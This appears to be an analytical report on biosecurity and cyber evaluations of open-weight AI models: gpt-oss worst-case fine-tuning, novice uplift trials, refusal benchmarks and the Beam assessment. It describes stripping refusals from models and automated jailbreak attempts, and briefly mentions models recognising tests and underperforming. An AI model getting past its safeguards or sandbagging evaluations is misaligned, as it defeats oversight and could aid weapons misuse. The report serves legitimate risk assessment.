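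OpenAI's answer was worst-case testing, which meant building and testing the version of a model that a capable adversary might build. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this is needed because the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are released.

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the means to gather specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Few terrorists fit that description, and OpenAI noted that some of the preparation would be beyond a novice. But altered models circulate, so a test that assumed an unskilled adversary would miss the risk from novices who download a model that someone more skilled has altered.

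OpenAI altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models. One version simply stopped refusing. Others went further and aimed for the highest possible capability in biology or in cybersecurity. The company didn't release any of them. (The cybersecurity version improved little and stayed below o3.)

After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model declined nearly 0% of unsafe requests, and its score on a difficult general science exam held up. OpenAI therefore found no loss of ability that might have acted as a safeguard, at least against an adversary with this much skill.

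### How the altered model scored

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own and compared the altered model with experts, o3 and three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | level, within the margin of error |
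| Little-known practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Debugging published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | below | below | slightly above R1 |
| Debugging unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | below | below | clearly above |

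The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. The altered version scored higher than the experts, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. Anyone who had tested only the released model would have recorded no ability on the test most directly concerned with weapons.

Refusals made much less difference on the other tests, because the ordinary model already answered their questions, which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

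The debugging tests, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, mattered most. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods and pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the company's four standard biology tests, all except debugging published protocols. OpenAI responded by adding the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model couldn't have seen in training. All the models scored below the experts on both debugging tests.

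Scoring below the experts on that test gives limited reassurance. o3's score was close enough to the median expert's for a technical correction to matter. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on the published protocols, one point above the median expert, but lowered the figure after doing more to stop the model finding the answers online. ChatGPT Agent had also scored below the experts, and OpenAI still treated it as High three weeks before.

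So a shortfall in debugging can't by itself explain why gpt-oss fell below the High threshold. The stronger argument was that it did no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI had classed o3 as below High. But the company had also just described o3 as one of the models on the cusp of that threshold. gpt-oss was slightly worse than o3 and ChatGPT Agent was above it, so there was a margin, though a thin one for an irreversible decision.

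### Did the release add little?

OpenAI's second conclusion, on marginal risk, was that gpt-oss might contribute a small amount of new biological capability but didn't substantially advance what was available. The evidence for this is better than in most earlier releases, but the comparisons behind it were uneven.

OpenAI did less to draw out the dangerous abilities of the open rivals than those of gpt-oss. It bypassed their refusals where necessary but didn't train them to be more dangerous, and in its own tests they couldn't search the web, while the altered gpt-oss could. In outside tests that SecureBio helped to run, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than R1 with web search. R1 was the only open rival in that comparison because the other two came out too late. OpenAI acknowledged some uncertainty about how well the search tool had worked.

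This unevenness probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that the altered gpt-oss scores 50 and an unaltered rival scores 46. If the same treatment would have raised the rival to 49, gpt-oss adds one point, not four. Correcting for the bias would therefore strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. OpenAI made this argument itself, saying that most differences in the setup should have helped its own model.

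The same correction also means that, if the rival's true worst case is 49, people could already download a more capable model than the published comparison shows. That would make the existing risk larger and the marginal risk from a new release smaller.

A fairer comparison is between the unaltered gpt-oss, without web search, and its unaltered rivals. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well. The exception was debugging unpublished protocols, where both the unaltered and the altered gpt-oss beat the rivals by more than chance would explain. This exception is concerning because the debugging tests carried a lot of weight.

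The comparison with o3 is biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested a version of o3 with its refusals switched off, which the public has never had, as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract from the closed model. An attacker using the public version has to get past its refusals and any other safeguards, and may get much less help. An open-weight model that scores slightly below the refusal-free o3 in laboratory tests can therefore still be more useful to that attacker than the public version of o3.

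An outside reviewer suggested measuring how much an attacker gains from a model that can't refuse by scoring a closed model's refusals as zero and seeing how far an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models hardly refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious requests. That is probably true of those tests, but it also means the study doesn't directly measure the attacker's advantage.

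The baseline also changed while OpenAI was working. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with R1. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI concluded, partly from their scores, that gpt-oss wouldn't advance the open frontier much. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen only because two other companies had released their models first. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested their models for biological risk.

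OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in this kind of reasoning. It warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High threshold without any one of them standing out, so developers should also consider absolute risk. It also expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach that threshold. The results of worst-case testing would then weigh against releasing them.

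### How far the worst case was the worst

A test like this finds an upper limit only if the testers try at least as hard as an attacker would. OpenAI had better tools and more experience than almost any attacker, which is a good reason to take its result seriously. But it also had a launch to prepare for, and it listed several ways it might have fallen short. Its specialist data were limited, and it gave the model fairly basic tools. Somebody might also restore knowledge that the company had filtered out before release, although a comparison with a similar model suggested this filtering had made little difference to biology scores.

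METR noted that OpenAI hadn't asked it to consider actors with more resources than the study allowed for. Its example was a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. Even without bad intentions, the company could give the next user a stronger starting point than the one OpenAI tested.

Unusually, OpenAI invited criticism before release. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. As a result, it added a debugging test, reported refusals separately from wrong answers and stated its assumptions about the attacker more clearly.

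In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether the company should publish the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

METR also complained that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement and has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore partly check the scores, but they can't check whether the scores justify a rating of "below High". Some secrecy about biological tests makes sense, but it is harder to see how revealing the number of tests a model must pass would help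 an attacker.

### What a test score leaves out

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both concern the help a model gives a person. The benchmarks OpenAI ran on gpt-oss had no human participants, so they couldn't show whether a novice could have acted on the answers.

Average scores also don't show how mistakes combine. If a project has 20 steps that must all go right, and a model gives good advice on each step 90% of the time, the whole project gets good advice only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. A user who checks the answers or tries again will do better. The seven specialists whom OpenAI asked to try ChatGPT Agent without refusals saw some of this problem. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, yet OpenAI reports that it still gave wrong details that could set a partly experienced user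 back by months.

Other errors make models look safer than they are. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes test scores as usually a lower bound on capability, because a motivated user with time and better tools may get more out of a model than a standard test does. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability. A low score can help rule out a danger, but only to the extent that the testers drew out the model's full ability. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one.

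Low scores have become rarer in any case. One of the outside tests used on gpt-oss covers practical knowledge of human pathogens. By November 2026, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had scored above the experts' 31% on it, so the test can no longer be used to clear any of them. The open-weight Beam scored highest, at 61%.

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues called for assessments with proper controls and realistic conditions. Worst-case testing can determine which version of an open model participants in a controlled trial should use, but it doesn't replace the trial. The obstacle to such trials is mostly money. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that testing each new model then costs a fraction of that, while a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might repeat such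 a trial once a year, but in 2025 new models came out every few weeks.

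## Trials with novices, mid-2025 to early 2026

In June 2025 Active Site, an American non-profit, brought 153 novices into a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to groups to test how much language models would help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes the experiment, the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

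The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million spent on one leading biology benchmark. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who works at METR, thinks people who can run such a trial are harder to find than money, since this one took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026).

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But about four-fifths were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they were better prepared than the average member of the public.

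Active Site gave all participants a four-hour course in using language models, then randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries above search results. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks in molecular biology, all with low-risk materials. Three formed a core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, offered no technical help and let them try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome before the work began, so it couldn't pick a more favorable one later. That matters because the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum was among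 the funders, and staff at several AI companies helped with the design.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

### What nine completions can exclude

Nine people finished the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished it, that group would have had the higher rate, at 7.8%.

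Completions were rare partly because the chances of passing each task multiply. If each of three tasks has a 40% success rate and success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance of passing all three is 6.4%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, makes the same point and concludes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

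Active Site chose the group sizes assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%.

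The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the one Active Site planned for, but it doesn't rule out that the model hinders novices or that it more than doubles their chances. At the top of that range, AI would add about ten successes per hundred attempts, which would matter a great deal if the attempts were real.

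The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. This gave them more data to work with, because many more people passed single tasks than the whole sequence. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, provided the statistical model's assumptions are right. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32.

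The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They tried several versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar overall estimates. The upper limit is probably the most useful number. Mid-2025 AI models may have helped a typical novice somewhat with a laboratory task, or not at all, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

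### Signs of faster progress

The AI group tended to do better on several other measures. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and on one of them it also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI passed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025).

That would normally count as statistically significant. But the trial compared the groups on four tasks besides the main outcome, and a standard correction for four comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0125, which this result does not meet. The researchers decided against a correction because each task tests a distinct skill. OpenAI had applied a correction in 2024, and critics attacked it for doing so.

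The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and an early lead therefore tends to carry through to later steps. A statistical analysis that treated each person's furthest step as a single result put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

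Getting further matters if people who get further would eventually finish. The trial stopped after eight weeks, but a patient attacker could continue for longer. Still, someone who gets stuck at a later step has not succeeded, and the trial has no data on what participants would have done with more time.

The nine people who finished hadn't carried out a complete project either. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and set the tasks separately. The researchers warn against concluding that participants could have completed a whole project on their own.

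### How forecasters took the result

Most experts had expected AI to help much more. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predicted success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest but also expected AI to double the success rate.

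The survey also covered what the trial implied about real danger, which hardly any other study has tried to quantify. Forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

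They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. That result would roughly double their estimate of the risk, to 0.7%, which suggests they saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak. These figures are opinions from people who had just misjudged the actual trial, but they give a numerical estimate of how much such a result should change beliefs about the risk.

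### Much larger gains on written tasks

Also in February 2026, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing AI, appeared to show the opposite. Its participants answered questions and did computing tasks from eight biology benchmarks, but did no laboratory work. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

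The novices were in two groups. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability between people. The other 47 novices had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single computing task, either with AI or without.

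Zhang describes participants with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is closer to three and a half times as high. The effect is large by either measure, and the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten most specialists, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with an average of about 22% for the specialists. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores. They were still wrong most of the time, and often didn't realise it. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, they averaged about 45%.

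AI made no measurable difference on one of the eight benchmarks. The organisers had given all the participants in that benchmark the key scientific paper, and Zhang suggests that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. If so, the result supports the old argument that models help mainly by finding and selecting information. But it is weak evidence, because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that benchmark.

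Surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one benchmark the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. On another the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices were discarding correct answers or never getting them from the models. They did outscore the best model on one general test of very hard questions, but some participants had found questions from that test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

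The UK AI Security Institute had found a similar effect on a written laboratory task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for an experiment, compared with non-experts using the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The report also states that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rate for a comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

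### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, very small laboratory comparison. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, attempted a common three-day procedure. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

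Three of the five novices with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final test confirmed the result for three of the four with AI and two of the three without.

The groups were so small that, even if AI made no difference, the AI group would be at least this far ahead on the first attempt about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results are therefore consistent with a large effect, a small one or none. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a test of whether such studies are feasible.

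Their advice on choosing a task is more useful than their numbers. They recommend one that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a study can't detect improvement among people who would have succeeded anyway. Their own task turned out to be too easy, while Active Site's sequence of tasks was so hard that hardly anyone completed it even with AI.

### Why the results differ

The two larger studies used many of the same models at about the same time, but one found a clear, large effect and the other found no significant effect on its main outcome. The results differ less than they seem to, partly because the studies report their figures in different ways. If accuracy without AI was 5%, the interval in the Scale AI and SecureBio study corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 to 5.3 times. The pooled estimate from Active Site's trial has an upper limit of 2.62, so the two ranges just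 overlap, although the central estimates are far apart.

The studies also defined success differently. Participants in the written study earned credit for each correct answer, and a wrong answer did not affect the next question. In the laboratory study, participants had to complete all three core tasks to achieve the main outcome, so a model could help with much of the work without raising the completion rate. This is also why Active Site's measures of partial progress are closer to the written results than its main result is.

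Doing something by hand is different from answering a question about it. Many biologists think the main thing that stops amateurs is a lack of "tacit knowledge", which people learn only through practice. Active Site's trial offers some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody work teaches things that text doesn't. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

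But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Their findings suggest that lack of manual skill explains less of the trial's result than it first appeared to. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the people with AI who started one task had followed a plan that could have worked, not 56 of 60 as the original data had suggested. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

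The true figure for everyone might be lower, since people who chose a bad plan may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and novices had little chance of noticing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and that the older models had performed much worse with badly written questions. Better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of practice, so if bad advice caused much of the failure, repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect. The forecasters, who answered before this analysis came out, had expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

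Skill in using the models probably mattered too. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and some people hardly used the models at all. Several participants in the written study had experience testing language models or writing instructions for them, which should have helped, but even they often did worse than the models alone.

In Active Site's trial, heavier users of the models did no better than lighter users on the one task with enough successes to check. The UK AI Security Institute found in its own laboratory studies that heavier users did better. Both findings are weak evidence about whether more use helps, because people choose how much to use a model. Someone may ask more questions because they are struggling, or because they are keen and careful.

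The benchmarks account for part of the gap. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and then judge the answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, observes that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. It introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, which may predict usefulness better but still tests a model without a novice using it.

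Together, the studies show that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' work on computer-based tasks. The models probably helped modestly in the laboratory, but nobody has measured that effect precisely.

### What the trials imply for stripped models

None of these trials gave one group a model with its refusals and another group the same model without them, so they don't measure what removing refusals adds.

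These trials come close to measuring what a novice gets from a capable model when refusals hardly interfere. Active Site's models had no safety classifiers, and Parry and colleagues write that some of them had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Neither account reports how often the models still refused, but refusals were probably rare anyway because the tasks were harmless, routine laboratory work. An open-weight model of the same ability with its refusals removed would presumably have helped about as much. The best open models of that summer were somewhat weaker than the best closed ones but have improved a good deal since.

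Adding a third group wouldn't easily solve the problem. If Active Site had given 77 more people the ordinary versions of the same models, those versions would have answered nearly everything on harmless tasks. The two AI groups would have done about equally well, and refusals would have seemed irrelevant. The groups would differ only on requests that the ordinary models refuse, and a responsible trial can't ask novices to carry those out. Researchers can study such requests on paper, as some did with Llama 2 in 2023, but then they are again measuring only written answers.

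In the written study, participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards in 89.6% of cases. Zhang concludes that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. A less alarming explanation is that many benchmark questions looked like ordinary science, so there was little for the safeguards to catch. Either way, refusals hardly hindered these participants, and a model with its refusals removed would have helped them little more on the same questions. Removing refusals would matter more for someone who asked openly for help with an attack or lacked the patience to rephrase.

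In some ways, the trials probably understate what a determined person could do with a downloaded model. Active Site's participants had to work alone and could use the models only during sessions. The owner of a downloaded model can use it at any hour, train it further and connect it to other software. The trial's paper says that its results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The trial may also overstate what a novice could do elsewhere, because a novice outside the trial wouldn't have Active Site's laboratory.

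All the participants were also novices or close to it, so the trials did not measure how much a model helps a trained biologist in the laboratory. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

Both large studies blocked AI for the comparison group, so they can't show how much risk one more open model adds. To measure that, a trial would have to give the comparison group the best open model already available. The difference between the groups would then probably be smaller and even harder to detect.

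The most awkward problem for open releases is that trial results may come after the weights are published. Righetti proposes that researchers run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each new model. If a trial found that a model already on the market was more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer would tighten the safeguards. METR states that this works only when a release is at least partly reversible, and developers cannot recall published weights.

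A developer of open models could instead rely on trials of closed models with similar abilities. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Active Site's trial took almost eight months from the first session to publication. At that pace, even if a trial began the day a closed model was released, its results might not be published until an equally capable open model came out.

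## 2026: open models near the frontier

During 2026, open models stayed a few months behind closed ones while both became much more capable. Researchers usually measure the gap by finding which earlier closed model a new open model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. The size of the gap depends on which abilities they compare.

Most estimates put open models three to six months behind the frontier in general ability, which covers a mixture of subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, at one point put the average lag at three months on its own index, and had raised that to four by May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from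 the previous December, which implies a lag of about six months.

Some of these figures probably overstate the open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Open models trailed by almost twice as much on the private ones, although some of the difference may come from hosting services that run open models badly. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The gap on the programming test is wider partly because the test is private, but also because the subjects differ and the science questions have become too easy to separate leading models.

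Governments have looked more closely at cyber skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and on start-to-finish attacks against simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that puts the cyber lag at six to seven months.

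The latest test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open models and the frontier had broadly held, but that openly available models had become much better at hacking. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, including Mythos 5. Five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost AISI about $42 to run.

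There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the closest finding, from the safety non-profit SaferAI, which found a leading Chinese open model only a few months behind two American closed ones on a set of cyber and biology tasks. That finding doesn't separate biology from cyber, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its own cyber results.

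### How much notice the lag gives

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. A dangerous new ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose provider can control its use, and some months later in an open one. In the meantime, defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses.

A few months is a useful amount of time for repairing software. In biology, Anthropic worries that a defence could take years, so a few months is long enough to find out what a closed model can do but too short to do much about it. Slow testing reduces the warning further. If open models lag closed ones by five months and testers take three months to recognise a closed model's ability, everyone else has only two months to respond.

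Open models have probably already reached the level of ability that led Anthropic and OpenAI to tighten their safeguards in May and July 2025. Neither company could rule out that its new model would give novices serious help with biological weapons. Even with a ten-month lag, the longest in AISI's range for that year, open models of similar ability would have appeared by May 2026. CAISI's comparison supports this, since GPT-5.2 is newer than either company's model. People can therefore download models with roughly the same general ability as those the two companies thought too risky to offer without classifiers and account monitoring. The companies were being cautious, so this doesn't prove that the open models can give novices that help. But the safeguards on the closed models now protect less than they did, because an attacker can use an open model instead.

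### What happens to the reassurance from 2025

The best open models of late 2026 almost certainly have greater general ability than any of the closed models that novices used in Active Site's laboratory trial, including GPT-5. In June, GLM-5.2 was already level with a successor to GPT-5, and Moonshot has since released two open models that outperformed GLM-5.2 in government cyber tests.

Biology scores suggest the same, though less precisely. In 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave results for 13 open models on a revised version of the test without the questions that need images. At least six scored above 50%. Specialists scored about the same on both versions (21.1% on the revised one), but models may find text questions easier than ones with images.

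The laboratory trial's upper limit, a tripling of a typical novice's chance of success at a task, doesn't apply to stronger models. The old results are now more useful as a rough minimum for how much a current open model can help a novice. In the written study, hosted models made novices more than three times as accurate. A novice with a good downloaded model could now presumably gain about as much, with no provider monitoring the use.

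How much a model helps depends on more than its general ability. Participants in both large studies could consult several models and use polished commercial products, and someone running a single open model may find it harder to use. On the other hand, 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the 2025 models' advice. The trial showed modest help from the models it tested, but it is no longer good evidence that open models give only modest help.

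### What governments tested before Kimi K3 became downloadable

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This gave governments eleven days to test the model before anyone could download it.

In a joint preliminary assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best closed models but better than GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers didn't need to remove K3's safeguards, because they never stopped it from attempting a task.

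The assessment, published four days before the weights were due, estimates K3's hacking ability but has no results on biological or chemical weapons. The two bodies may have kept such results confidential, which would be understandable, or they may have run out of time. They say that the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the model's weights and included a biology test. CAISI recorded how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, and found that the Chinese open models complied much more often than the American closed ones. It didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measured willingness to answer rather than capability. CAISI also left the models' refusal training in place, and it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

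### How often open models refuse

SecureBio has made the broadest comparison of refusals in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers, including both open and closed models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three groups:

- 249 prompts that a model should refuse for everyone, because the information could contribute to a catastrophe
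- 149 about legitimate research that others could exploit, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists
- 144 harmless questions, some of them close to sensitive topics, which a model should always answer

Refusal rates on the first two groups of prompts ranged from under 10% for the least cautious model to almost 100% for the most cautious. The best open model refused less than half. Caution made the models only slightly less useful, since almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly borderline.

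SecureBio also saw refusal rates change while it was finishing the study. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more often because Google had added a check outside the model, while two other closed models became less cautious. The developer of an open model can't add such a check to the copies people already have.

Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, later ran the same prompts on 13 open models. Three of them, including Beam, refused more than 60% of the dangerous prompts, and none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. A panel of three of the tested models decided which responses counted as refusals. This overlap is less worrying than it would be if the panel were judging quality, because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise.

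How much removing refusals adds depends on how often the original model refuses. In the 2023 experiment, the ordinary Llama 2 refused almost every request, so the stripped version behaved very differently. But most of the open models in Reflection's comparison already answer about two-thirds or more of the questions that specialists think they should decline. Removing refusals from one of these models would add less, and most of the risk comes from what the model can do. It matters more for the minority of open models whose developers have carefully trained them to refuse.

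### Reflection's assessment of Beam

Beam is in that minority. Reflection published an unusually detailed biological assessment when it released the weights in November 2026. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on four tests of knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Scores of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
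| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | up to 47.9% |
| Virology, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | up to 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 48.3% to 61% |

Experts' scores look low partly because the marking is strict. On all but the research problems, each question lists at least four statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Four statements allow 16 combinations, so a guess would be right about 6% of the time. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their own specialities, while the models answered all of them, so the models' lead is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

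Beam was unexceptional in general biology, coming eighth of 13 on both of the first two tests. Reflection also set two groups of ten tasks in which models used software to solve multi-step design problems, and let every model try each task three times. Beam came eleventh on average in both groups. When only the best attempt counted, it rose to fifth in one group and solved all ten tasks in the other. Someone using a downloaded model can try again as often as they like, so the best attempt may be the better guide to risk.

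Reflection relied on thinner evidence for chemical weapons. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on a public multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. Reflection did not assess radiological and nuclear weapons separately, and they appear only in a list of topics on which outside testers tried to provoke harmful answers.

### No test with refusals removed

Reflection's biological assessment doesn't report any test of Beam with its refusals removed, or of a version trained to be as capable as possible in biology. OpenAI had run both tests on gpt-oss 15 months earlier.

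An outside company, Gray Swan, tried to get past Beam's refusals by prompting. Its automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological scenarios and succeeded in fewer than half of them. This is a demanding test of refusal training, but its results apply mainly to people who use Beam through someone else's service and can't alter the weights.

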